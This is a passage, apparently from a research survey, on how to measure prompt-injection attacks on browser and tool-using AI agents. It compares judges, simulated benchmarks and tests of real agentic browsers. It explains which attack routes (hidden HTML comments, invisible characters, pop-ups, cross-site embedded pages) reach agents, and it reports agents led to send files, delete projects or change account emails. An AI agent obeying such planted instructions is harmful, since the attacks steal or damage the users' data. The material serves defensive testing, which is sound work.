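The code judge and the model judge nearly agree on full success, at about 5% each. Counting partial compliance as well raises the figure to 7.6% with the code judge and 12.6% with the model judge. The extra partial cases include answers that quoted the attacker's text, calls with incomplete details, and runs in which the agent changed its plan but didn't finish the attack.

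The two judges' totals were similar, but they disagreed about some individual runs. For attacks with obfuscated wording, the code judge found full success in 13.6% of runs and the model judge in only about 9%. According to Ying and colleagues, a rule can match a tool call or a target string in these runs even though the agent never carried out the attacker's goal. For some other wordings, the model judge counted more successes, which partly offset the difference in the totals. The researchers didn't compare either judge with human verdicts, so their data can't show which one was right more often.

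The choice of goals had an even larger effect. Three of the 35 goals required only that a certain string appear in the agent's answer. The model judge found full success in 35.7% of the runs with these goals, and in 2.5% of the runs with the 32 goals that required an action. The three goals account for about 1,250 runs and about 445 of the judge's 772 successes, which is more than half. For the expense form, success on a goal of the first kind would mean a strange phrase in the summary, while success on one of the second kind could mean a stolen file. Ying and colleagues rightly recommend reporting the two rates separately.

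### State checks and model judges

AgentDojo's scoring code checks what changed in the simulated world, while the code judge for DeepSeek Harness mostly checks recorded calls and answers. Both always give the same verdict for the same record. But they can only find what their programmers anticipated, and a rule that is too strict or too loose will be wrong in the same way in every run.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a rule of this kind in AgentDojo. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The scoring code checked that the colleague's inbox had gained exactly one message, so an agent that sent the correct summary and then another message failed. The team also found planted texts that overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. After they repaired both kinds of fault, GPT-4o's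 completion rate during attacks rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Anyone using the original version would have blamed those failures on the attack.

A model judge could have recognised the correct summary despite the extra message. It can also assess qualities that no exact rule can check, such as whether a summary is accurate. But it has to read a record that contains the planted instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. If so, the judge would be most likely to miss the strongest attacks. The nine judge errors in the Tencent study don't measure this risk, since a hijacked judge would probably return a normal-looking verdict.

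There is a strong case for using code to judge attacks, because the testers choose the attacker's goal and so know in advance which address or account number to look for. A model judge is more useful for finding records that a person should read, which is also how Ying and colleagues suggest using theirs. For ordinary tasks with open-ended results, a team may have to use a model judge, and should then compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

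### Are the simulated tasks too easy?

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the tasks in these benchmarks make certain defences look more effective than they are. In AgentDojo, an agent can often plan all its steps from the user's request alone. To pay the bill, it reads the file and sends the money. A defence can therefore fix the plan before the agent reads any outside text and block any other action, with almost no downside for the user. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through.

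AgentDyn also criticizes these benchmarks for rarely including helpful instructions in outside text. A real checkout page may tell the customer to log in first, and an agent that ignores every instruction on the page will not get past it. The benchmarks' tasks are also short, averaging 3.5 steps in AgentDojo. AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps and about three applications each. Every task requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction. AgentDyn combines these tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases.

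The table compares published results for GPT-4o on the two benchmarks. The first AgentDojo row comes from Debenedetti and colleagues, and the other AgentDojo rows use figures collected by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. The AgentDyn figures come from Li and colleagues.

| Defence | AgentDojo: benign completion | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign completion | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
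| None | 69.0% | 47.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 71.7% | 41.7% | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The tool filter shows the problem most clearly. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model chooses the tools that the task seems to need, and the agent can use no others. This looks like an excellent defence on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it removes tools that the agent needs later, and the agent finishes 8.3% of its tasks. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent starts, and the agent finishes none of its AgentDyn tasks. Attack success rates are still low with both defences, but mainly because the agent can do so little.

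AgentDyn requires replanning in all of its tasks, against about 6% in AgentDojo, and real work is probably somewhere in between. A company whose agent only fills in expense forms might do well with a fixed plan. CaMeL's zeros also call for some caution. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn runs because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. It is unclear how much such policies would have helped.

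AgentDyn's attacks are not clearly stronger either. Li and colleagues point out that attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, succeeded 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo. But attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded less often on AgentDyn. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and say they mainly wanted to measure whether defences leave the agent useful. They also think many newer models have trained on AgentDojo's best-known attack. The DeepSeek results fit this explanation. Under the code judge, an attack of the same name succeeded in 2.9% of text runs and 3.8% of file runs, compared with 5.5% and 5.9% when the goal was stated plainly.

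Bhagwatkar and colleagues make a different criticism, that the benchmarks are so easy they can't distinguish good defences from mediocre ones. Their Sanitizer, a simple filter, stopped every attack on AgentDojo and nearly every one in *InjecAgent*. When they let an attacker revise the planted text against the filter, 30% of attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks eventually got through, so the filter's earlier perfect result on AgentDojo was due more to the fixed attacks than to the filter itself.

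They found a more basic fault in Agent Security Bench, another live-model benchmark. Its harness added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted any use of these tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose freely, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. They advise against using this benchmark or *InjecAgent*, which has no measure of completed tasks, but they published a corrected version of AgentDojo.

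The original AgentDojo paper already warned in 2024 that the tool filter would fail when the agent can't know its tools in advance. It also reported that in 17% of its cases the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. AgentDojo was designed so that others could add tasks and attacks, and the paper suggested adding tasks that defeat the tool filter. AgentDyn, which follows AgentDojo's structure, largely provides them. These harder tasks have not replaced the older ones, partly because of cost. *AutoDojo* ran only two models on AgentDyn for this reason.

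### What the simulation leaves out

No browser loads a page in any of these tests. When AgentDojo's agent opens a website, the tool returns a few lines of plain text. In one AgentDojo task, the planted text is in the main text of a harmless person's own website, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic. AgentDyn returns HTML, the code from which a browser builds a page, and allows planted text only in places where an outsider could buy space or write, such as an advertising banner. Even with HTML, these tests don't check what a browser would display or what the agent's own software would extract from the displayed page.

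The DeepSeek assessment suggests how much this step can matter. One kind of planted text used Unicode characters that are invisible to a reader. It never succeeded as plain text under the code judge, but it succeeded in 116 of 455 runs (25.5%) in file form, where the harness built a file and extracted the text from it. With chat messages, the rate fell from 9.5% as text to 1.3% as files. A team that tests only one form may therefore underestimate how often an attack succeeds.

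Simulated tools also make it easy for the agent to act. To pay the supplier, the model names a payment tool and supplies an amount and an account number. On a real page, it has to find the right field, type into it and click the right button, which may have moved or be hidden behind a pop-up. An agent that would be hijacked in the simulation might fail at these steps, and so might an agent doing its assigned task.

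The tests also mostly leave out logging in, because the simulated tools usually act with the user's authority from the start. In some AgentDyn tasks, the agent must fetch a one-time login code from an email, but no test here uses a browser signed in to the employee's mail, bank and company files at the same time.

Finally, a call to a model's API doesn't include all the safeguards of a finished product. A company may add its own filters, block certain sites, or have the agent ask the user before it sends anything. Simulations can unintentionally remove such protection. Li and colleagues' agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, but there was no simulated user to answer, so the researchers instructed them to finish every task without asking. This let them measure completion of benign tasks, but in a real product the employee might have read the question, seen the stranger's address and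 said no.

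## What can only a real browser show?

In a browser test, the supplier's page passes through a browser and the agent's software before the model reads it, and either may drop the planted instruction.

### Three forms of one page

A browser agent may receive a page as source code, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot. Many agents combine them.

The page source is the HTML that the server sends. Besides the visible text, it contains layout instructions, scripts and programmers' comments. The browser uses the source to build a structure called the DOM (Document Object Model), which scripts can then change. A review that a script loads after the page opens is therefore in the DOM but not in the source. The browser derives the accessibility tree from the DOM, mainly so that screen readers can describe a page to blind users. The tree lists headings, text, fields and buttons, and leaves out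 most of the layout. A screenshot is a picture of what the browser is displaying at that moment.

The same planted text can survive in one form and vanish from another. This is what typically happens:

| Planted text | Page source | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible review or comment | present, unless a script loads it later | present | present |
| Programmer's note in the code | present | absent | absent |
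| Text hidden by the page's styling | present | depends on how the page hides it | absent |
| Text further down the page | present | present | absent until the agent scrolls |
| Words inside a picture | absent | absent, unless the page also describes the picture | present |
| Written description of a picture | present | present | normally absent |

An instruction hidden in an HTML comment on the supplier's page will reach an agent that reads the page's source, but not one that works only from screenshots, even if both use the same model. A team that tests its agent with a different form of the page than its product uses can therefore miss an attack that works on the product, or worry about one that can't reach it.

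It is often hard to tell from outside which form of a page a finished product uses. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome picked up hidden elements on a test page, while Brave Leo, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet did not. Claude for Chrome apparently used two forms on one page, because it read hidden text in the main page but only the displayed part of content embedded from other sites. The same hidden sentence might therefore reach the agent from the main page but not from an embedded advertisement.

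The form in which an agent receives a page also affects how well it works. In *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ordinary browser tasks, Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of the tasks with both the DOM and screenshots, and 59.2% with the DOM alone. Screenshots raised the completion rate by about 6 percentage points on the easiest tasks and about 23 on the hardest. A defence that withholds screenshots or the page's code will probably cause the agent to complete fewer tasks, and only a test with real pages can measure how many fewer.

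### Acting on the page

Agents find the fields and buttons on a real page in different ways. Some receive a numbered list of its elements and reply with the number of the one to click. Others work from a screenshot and give coordinates.

*WASP*, the 2025 benchmark for web agents, includes both arrangements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked from screenshots of a complete desktop and had to open Firefox, type the address and log in before it could start the user's task. In early trials, Firefox's offer to save the password distracted it so often that the researchers added an instruction to dismiss the offer. Even with that instruction, it finished only 2% of a set of ordinary tasks that involved no attack, often because it had forgotten the starting address by the time it was logged in. GPT-4o, which started from a logged-in page and chose from numbered elements, finished 19%.

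Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Gemini 3 Pro completed 86.4% of the easiest WebForge tasks, taking 12 browser actions on average, but only 58.0% of the hardest, which took 45. An attacker's goal can also take many steps. To add a stranger to a project, for instance, a hijacked agent has to find the settings page and the right form, enter a name, choose a role and save.

A browser also holds the user's logins. In all seven browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied, the agent could view pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in Agent Mode needed a setting for this. If the employee has webmail open beside the supplier's page, the agent may have access to both, and the employee's account on each site determines what the agent can do there.

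A test in a real browser also includes the product's own safeguards. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks, and Google has a mechanism that is supposed to limit Gemini to sites related to the task. Several agents asked the user for confirmation before acting, which often stopped the researchers' simple attacks. The researchers doubt that people read such requests carefully, and cite older studies of browser warnings in which many users did not. Counting every request for confirmation as a successful defence therefore assumes that users read them carefully.

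### Where the pages come from

Live websites are the most realistic source of test pages, but they change. Yuan and colleagues collected figures showing that 12% of a sample from Mind2Web, a set of tasks on 137 websites, had expired within a year, and that nearly half of the original tasks were out of date within two. Results from a small selection of live sites can also be misleading. The agent Browser Use had a reported score of about 90% on a benchmark with 15 live sites, but reached only 30% on one with 136 sites and human grading.

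Security testers also can't plant instructions on other people's live pages unless the site lets anyone write there. Even then, ordinary visitors' agents might read the instructions.

Many teams therefore host their own copies of websites. They can plant text wherever an attacker could write it, and restore the site to the same state before every run. But these copies usually lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections of the real web, and they take a lot of work to build. Yuan and colleagues cite a simulated company that took about 3,000 person-hours to build for 175 tasks.

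WebForge is designed to resolve this conflict between realism, reproducibility and scale, which its paper calls a "trilemma". It uses four AI agents in sequence. The first plans a task, the second builds a website for it, and the third repairs the site and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. The fourth carries out the planned solution in a real browser and rejects the task if the solution fails. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed. Each site is a set of static files that a team can copy and open without a server.

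This improves reproducibility and scale, but it is less certain to improve realism. A generated site imitates only the disturbances its makers thought of, and it has no server, no other users and no accounts outside the browser. The final check also removes every task that the validating agent couldn't complete when given the solution, so it may remove some of the awkward pages that trouble agents on the real web along with the broken ones.

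WebForge measures task completion and contains no attacks. To use its sites for security tests, a team would have to plant attack text in places where an outsider could write. The team would also need new scoring code. WebForge checks only the agent's final output, so an agent that sent a file to a stranger would still pass if it reported the correct price.

### Altering real pages in transit

Another way is to fetch the real page and change it before the agent receives it. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that does this, designed for companies that let their agents visit only approved sites. Such an agent can't open a benchmark's hostile pages unless the company relaxes the rule, and then the company is no longer testing the agent as it normally runs.

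IPI-proxy sits on the network between the agent and the website. It forwards the agent's request unchanged, plants an instruction in the HTML that comes back and passes the altered page to the agent. The website itself doesn't change. For the expense form, the agent would open the supplier's real page at its real address, with the added instruction that only this agent receives.

The tool comes with 820 attack texts from six earlier collections, including AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP. A tester presents the text as a programmer's note, as invisible text or as part of an ordinary-looking paragraph, and places it in one of six positions in the page. This gives 820 × 3 × 6 = 14,760 possible variants of a single page. Varying the presentation while keeping the text fixed would show which of the three presentations an agent reads. A separate server records a successful theft when the agent sends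 data to it.

The paper describes the tool but reports no test results. It doesn't name any agent that the researchers attacked or give an attack success rate, so it is evidence that such tests are feasible, but not of how secure any agent is.

The proxy can make tests unrealistic because it can write anywhere in the HTML, including the page's header, where someone posting a comment can't write. Many sites also filter the comments they accept and would remove a hidden programmer's note. Chen and colleagues justify the tool by pointing to attackers who edit wikis, post comments or control an embedded widget, so testers should place text only where such an attacker could.

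The recording server records only agents that contact it, so it would miss an agent that obeyed an instruction to change the employee's password on the approved site. The proxy alters only HTML, so it would not alter a review that the page's scripts load separately in another format. Because the website is live, the page may change between runs, and a hijacked agent may take real actions on the site.

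### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* uses a self-hosted clone of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and a self-hosted forum filled with pages from Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user who can open an issue or write a post or comment, but can't change the layout, create pop-ups or edit what others wrote. Attackers in many earlier studies had more power because they controlled the whole site. But an attacker who owned a shop's checkout page could collect the customer's card number without hijacking an agent.

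The attacker has 21 goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum. They include stealing an access key, deleting a project, giving a stranger ownership of a project and changing the user's account email. The researchers checked by hand that each goal was achievable on the site. They paired each goal with two easy user tasks, such as commenting on an issue, and delivered the attacker's instruction in two ways, in the page text and in a link's address. This makes 21 × 2 × 2 = 84 cases per agent.

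The table gives two scores. "Began" means that a model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and found that the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. "Finished" means that a later check of the site's state found the result the attacker wanted.

| Agent | Form of the page | Began | Finished | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | accessibility tree | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
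| GPT-4o | accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | tree and marked screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| o1, instructions in the "system" message | accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| o1, instructions in the "developer" message | accessibility tree | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

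GPT-4o with screenshots began to follow the attacker in 36 of the 84 cases but finished the attacker's task in only 3, a pattern the researchers call "security through incompetence". A company that saw only the "finished" column might conclude that the agent resists 96% of attacks. The researchers went through one set of its runs by hand and found that in nearly half of them, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. Later it often clicked on something irrelevant while its reasoning still aimed at the attacker's goal, and sometimes it drifted back to the user's task.

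Such protection disappears when a better model takes over. OpenAI's o1 completed the most ordinary tasks, at 21%, and also the most attacks. But ability doesn't fully explain the results, since GPT-4o with the accessibility tree completed 19% of ordinary tasks and only one attack. Memory probably played a part. GPT-4o's agent code showed the model only the current page, its address and the user's request. Once the agent left the page with the planted text, the model could lose access to the attacker's instruction unless the address repeated it. The code around o1 kept the last few pages in view. A team could therefore make its agent easier to hijack by giving it a longer memory, without changing the model.

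The two versions of o1 show why a team needs both scores. Moving the developer's instructions from one type of message to another reduced the number of attacks the agent began from 72 to 49, but the number it finished only fell from 14 to 13. A team that looked only at the first score would have overestimated how much the change reduced the damage.

The form of the page also mattered partway through an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to follow an instruction in a link's address in 81% of cases but never reached the attacker's goal. With the instruction in the page text, it began in only 26% of cases but reached the goal in 7%. The researchers suggest that a screenshot may not show the whole address, so the agent could follow the link and then not see what it was supposed to do there. There were 42 cases of each kind, so 7% is just three successes and the difference in reaching the goal could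 be luck, but the difference in how often the agent began is much too large to be.

The control run described for AgentDojo, in which the user directly asks the agent to do what the attacker wants, can also help distinguish incompetence from resistance in browser tests. If the agent easily adds a new project owner when the user asks but not under attack, it is probably resisting the planted text or losing track of it, and the tester should be able to tell which from the log.

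WASP's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Gemini 3 Pro scores 75.9% on WebForge. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but that result makes it hard to keep relying on agents' clumsiness for security. The "finished" figures in the table are best read as describing the agents WASP tested, not as a forecast for current ones.

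### Attacks that appear on the screen

An instruction usually has to be visible on the page to reach an agent that works from screenshots. People could see it too, but they often give a task to an agent so that they don't have to watch. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that use visible instructions, with 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The attack appeared as a pop-up on the first three, and as a message or an email on the others. The planted text was also in the page's HTML, so agents that read code could find it as well.

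The researchers tested two types of agent. Anthropic's computer-use agent controlled a complete desktop inside a container, including its files and command line. The open-source agent Browser Use worked only in the browser but had access to a real Google Drive account created for the tests. Three language models voted on whether each agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Their votes matched human verdicts 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completion.

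Agents running on Browser Use often completed almost as many attacks as they attempted. GPT-5 attempted every attack on the imitation Amazon site and completed 96.5%. GPT-4o, however, attempted 94.7% of the attacks on the imitation BBC site and completed only 49.1%. UI-TARS, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, fell for the attacks but couldn't carry them out, like the weaker agents in WASP, so the researchers left it out of their main results.

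Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in both types of agent:

| Imitated site | Desktop agent: attempted | Desktop agent: completed | Browser Use: attempted | Browser Use: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% | 31.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | 59.4% | 36.7% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 19.4% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 59.0% | 46.2% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Email | 38.5% | 37.2% | 41.7% | 36.7% |

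Cao and colleagues attribute the desktop agent's lower rates to Anthropic's training and to an extra layer of protection in its framework. This may partly explain the results on the first three sites, but on Messenger the same model did worse in the protected agent, and on email the two agents hardly differed. The agents also faced different cases, because many of the desktop attacks involved files on the computer. Repeating the same cases on the same agent with the extra protection switched off would isolate its effect.

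The study's breakdown of what the desktop agents did is better evidence of resistance. An agent resists an attack when it identifies the attack and declines to act, not when it clicks in the wrong place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognised the attack in about two thirds of cases on the BBC and Booking.com imitations, but on email both Claude models recognised fewer than 16% of attacks.

The user's task also greatly affected how often the agent attempted an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the email attacks when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but 16.67% when the user wanted a summary. Sending an extra email looks natural while writing replies. The expense form involves both filling in fields and sending an email, so a team that tested only the form-filling could get a reassuring result that may not apply to the whole task.

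One weakness is the use of pop-ups, which WASP excluded because ordinary users of a site can't create them. An advertiser or a compromised site might, but the near-perfect success rates on three of the five sites depend on an attacker with that power. Any stranger can send a message or an email, and the success rates for those were lower, though still high. For GPT-5, the completed share was 76.7% on Messenger and 50.0% on email.

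### What testers found in finished browsers

Tests that run research agents on copied websites don't cover the browsers people install. Those browsers have their own rules about what the agent may read and do, and outsiders usually can't read the code to find those rules. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built small test websites, opened them in each browser and manually asked its agent about them.

They concentrated on the same-origin policy. An origin is, roughly, one website, and the policy stops pages from different origins from reading or changing each other. For example, a malicious page can't read a bank account open in another tab, or the contents of a page from another origin embedded in its own. An agent with access to both pages could carry information between them for the attacker.

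The table gives some of their results. For the last column, the researchers asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. This makes the attack easier than a real injection, where the user gives no such permission.

| Product | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Obeys the page in the simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | no | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas, normal mode | no | with permission | with permission |
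| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes, in a new mode | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |

Four of the seven products could both read across sites and act on a page. In these products, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The researchers demonstrated a theft on one of them, Atlas in Agent Mode. A test page obtained content from an embedded page of a different origin, and in a second version the embedded page obtained content from the page around it. The second version is more worrying because advertisements on email sites are embedded in the same way.

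The study shows that the conditions for such a theft exist in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, but not that the theft works. The researchers had no working injection for these three and weren't trying to develop a sophisticated one, so a "no" in the last column means one naive attempt failed.

Edge and Firefox AI Mode were safer because they did less for the user. Edge's agent read open tabs from different sites without asking, but it couldn't type into any page, so it had no obvious way to send the information out. This is why an agent's abilities to read and to act have to be considered together. Firefox AI Mode was even stricter, giving its agent only the text of the outer page, and only after the user had pressed a button to summarise it.

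Other findings depended on the real product. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside pages, including embedded pages from other sites. Comet answered a question about a fictional person by combining facts from several sites the researchers had visited earlier, which suggests that a false statement on one site could turn up in an answer much later, even without a planted instruction. A test that starts every run with an empty memory would not reveal this.

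The vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection is partly fair about what the study proved, but the underlying problem remains because an attacker needs only one injection that works. Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, but a later University of Washington account lists it as having declined too. According to the same account, Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

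The security company Trail of Bits met a similar reaction from the vendors of agentic browsers, who declined to coordinate on disclosure. Its post *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore doesn't name the products, though it reports working exploits against them, including data theft and confusion between login sessions. Readers can't check whether a particular browser has the fault or whether its maker has since fixed it. Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

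A rule against moving data between sites would stop some thefts but not all. In a scenario from *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a defence for browser agents, a stranger's direct message on a social network leads the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the public profile. The rule wouldn't stop this because everything happens on one site. It can also interfere with harmless work, such as copying an invoice number from a supplier's page into the company's expense form at an employee's request. A browser test therefore needs attacks within a site and across sites, along with ordinary tasks that move data between sites.

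A major disadvantage of testing finished products is that testers can rarely see inside them. When an agent ignored an embedded page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner often couldn't tell whether its software had left the page out of the model's input or the model had declined to discuss it. The difference matters because a better-worded attack might overcome a refusal but can't make the model read text it never receives. Asking the agent doesn't settle the question, since its account of how it works may be wrong.

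The products also change quickly. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study. In early trials, Atlas in normal mode sometimes included embedded pages in its summaries, but it had stopped by the time of the main tests. Atlas is reportedly closing, after which nobody could repeat the one successful attack on the product where it worked. A result for a finished browser needs a date, a version number and the settings used, and the team has to rerun the test after an update.

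## How well do the cheaper tests predict the realistic one?

A team may use a cheaper test to estimate the attack success rate, for instance when deciding whether an agent is safe enough to release, or only to find out which of two models, or two versions of its own agent, is safer. A test can give a rate three times too high and still rank the two correctly, so how well it predicts the realistic test has to be judged separately for each use.

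No published study appears to have run the same attacks in a mock test, a live-model test and a browser test. Aljumaily and colleagues used both scripted and live models, but simulated the tools each time. The studies that use a real browser or desktop each make only part of this comparison.

### A worked example

Take the attack on the expense form, with invented numbers. In a browser, the planted instruction reaches the model in 60% of runs, because the agent sometimes fills in the form without scrolling that far. The model then proposes to email the file in 30% of the runs where it has read the instruction. Half of those emails leave, and the monitor or a misplaced click stops the rest. The attack success rate is

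0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09

A live-model test that puts the text straight into the model's input, and counts a proposed email as a success, would report 0.30.

Suppose the team considers a second model that is more careful but also better at using web pages. It proposes the theft only 20% of the time, but its reach and effect are both 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162. The second model looks safer in the live-model test (0.20 against 0.30), but the first looks safer in the browser test (0.09 against 0.162). The order reverses because the first model proposes the theft 1.5 times as often, but the second model's reach and effect multiply to 0.81, which is 2.7 times the first model's 0.30. A live-model test ranks two candidates correctly if they have the same reach and effect. That is roughly true when a team compares the same agent with and without a warning in the prompt, but much less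 so when it compares a weak model with a strong one.

The live-model test has given too high a rate so far, but it can also give one that is too low if the simulation leaves out a route the attacker can use. Suppose the stranger puts the instruction inside a picture on the supplier's page. A harness that gives the model only the page's text never delivers this attack, so it measures a rate of 0. The real agent works from screenshots, so the instruction reaches the model in 90% of runs. If the model proposes the theft in 40% of those runs and half of the resulting emails are sent, the true rate is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. The live-model test would also rank the two attacks in the wrong order, since it gives 0.30 for the text and 0 for the picture, while the rates in the browser are 0.09 and 0.18.

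In the Tencent team's assessment of DeepSeek Harness, invisible characters never worked as plain text but did work in a quarter of the runs with files. A live-model result is therefore, at best, an upper limit on the rate for the routes that the testers included, and the real rate could be higher.

### The same forms in a simulated web and in Chromium

Hashmi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of a simulated web with a real browser. They trained a small agent, based on a 4-billion-parameter model, in three rounds on simulated form-filling tasks. They ran the untrained agent and the version from each round on their 150 test tasks, three times in each setting, without attacks. In the simulation, a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. In Chromium, code checked the submitted form, and the same judge also read the record of each run. The middle column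 below is calculated from their published counts.

| Version of the agent | Simulated web, model judge | Chromium, same model judge | Chromium, state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 31.1% | 25.56% |
| After round 1 | 78.00% | 38.9% | 31.78% |
| After round 2 | 77.11% | 48.7% | 43.56% |
| After round 3 | 79.33% | 49.8% | 44.44% |

The simulation failed to estimate the completion rate accurately, giving the untrained agent almost three times the rate that the state check found in the browser.

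The simulation did better at ranking the agent's versions. Both settings put the untrained agent last and the fully trained one first, but the two middle versions swapped places. In the simulation they differed by only 4 of 450 runs, well within the variation between repetitions. In the browser they differed by 53 runs, and the version from round 2 won in each of the three repetitions. So the simulation mostly failed to detect an improvement. Over all three rounds, the agent's score rose 4 percentage points in the simulation and 19 in the browser. A team that chose versions by their simulated score might have stopped after round 1, because the round 2 score was slightly lower, and missed about 12 points of improvement in the browser.

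Five of the six possible pairs came out in the same order, but the models were all versions of one small model, so the result is weak evidence about how well a simulation would rank models from different developers.

#### Why the two settings disagree

Hashmi and colleagues list three differences between the settings and say that they did not separate their effects.

One is how the software handles the agent's actions. The simulating model tolerated badly formed actions, while the browser code rejected them. The untrained agent had at least one action rejected in 132 of its 450 browser runs, usually because it had added an unwanted instruction to press Enter when filling in a field. After round 3, the number of runs with a rejected action was 67. The paper's main text attributes the lower rates in the browser to these rejections. That is hard to accept as the main reason, because the appendix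 reports that at most 2.9% of any version's runs failed solely through a rejected action. Each rejection also used up one of the agent's 12 allowed actions, so the full effect may be somewhat larger.

The agent also read different descriptions of the page: in Chromium, a listing that code derived from the live page, and in the simulation, whatever the simulating model wrote. The model's text could include a value the agent had never entered, so an agent that typed the wrong invoice number might see the right one in the form.

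The remaining difference is grading, and the published counts give a rough estimate of its effect. With the same model judge in both settings, the untrained agent's rate still fell by 44 points, from 74.89% to 31.1%. Switching from the judge to the state check lowered it by fewer than 6 more points. The judge may still have contributed to the 44-point drop, because in the simulation it read the simulated pages and could be misled by the same false values as the agent. It was also poor at arithmetic, and during training it accepted two forms with totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct total was 21,042.

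Most browser failures were ordinary mistakes. The untrained agent submitted a form with at least one wrong value in 58.0% of runs, and the fully trained one still did so in 50.7%. The simulation was most misleading for tasks that ask for the cheapest item meeting several conditions. The judge accepted 40% to 58% of the simulated runs on these tasks, depending on the version, but no version passed the state check in any of its 60 browser runs.

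On individual tasks, failure in the simulation predicted the browser result better than success did. The untrained agent passed the browser's state check in about 10% of cases when it failed the task in the simulation, and in 31% when it succeeded there. After training, the figures were 8% and 54%. A team could therefore use such a simulation to discard versions that can't do the work, but a high score doesn't prove that a version will succeed in the browser.

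#### Robustness to attack

Hashmi and colleagues then trained the agent against planted instructions, which raised its completion rate under attack by a frontier model, Kimi-K3, from 23.00% to 30.72%. They did all the training and testing in the simulation and never ran the resulting versions in the browser, so it is unknown whether the agent would also be more robust there.

The attacks depended on the model simulating the page. The attacking model requested a planted notice, and the simulating model determined how it appeared, softening or dropping requests that looked implausible. When Kimi-K3 was the attacker, the text it requested appeared in 72% to 81% of runs. For the weaker attackers used in training, the exact marker they requested appeared in fewer than 0.5%.

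The simulated page could also behave as the attacker's text claimed it would. After a planted warning, the simulating model sometimes responded to the agent's click on the submit button with a notice that the submission was blocked. On a real supplier's page, a comment can't disable the form. In 13.4% of the cases where one of the training attackers turned a success into a failure, the agent took exactly the same actions as without the attack, and only its final message was different. Some of these attacks would probably have had no effect in a browser, but others might have worked better there because a browser displays the attacker's text as written.

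### How closely do simulated tools match real ones?

A language model that imitates a website or a tool has to keep track of what each action changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on this with 400 recorded tool calls. For each call, the model received the data stored beforehand, the call itself and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The researchers compared these predictions with the result of running the code.

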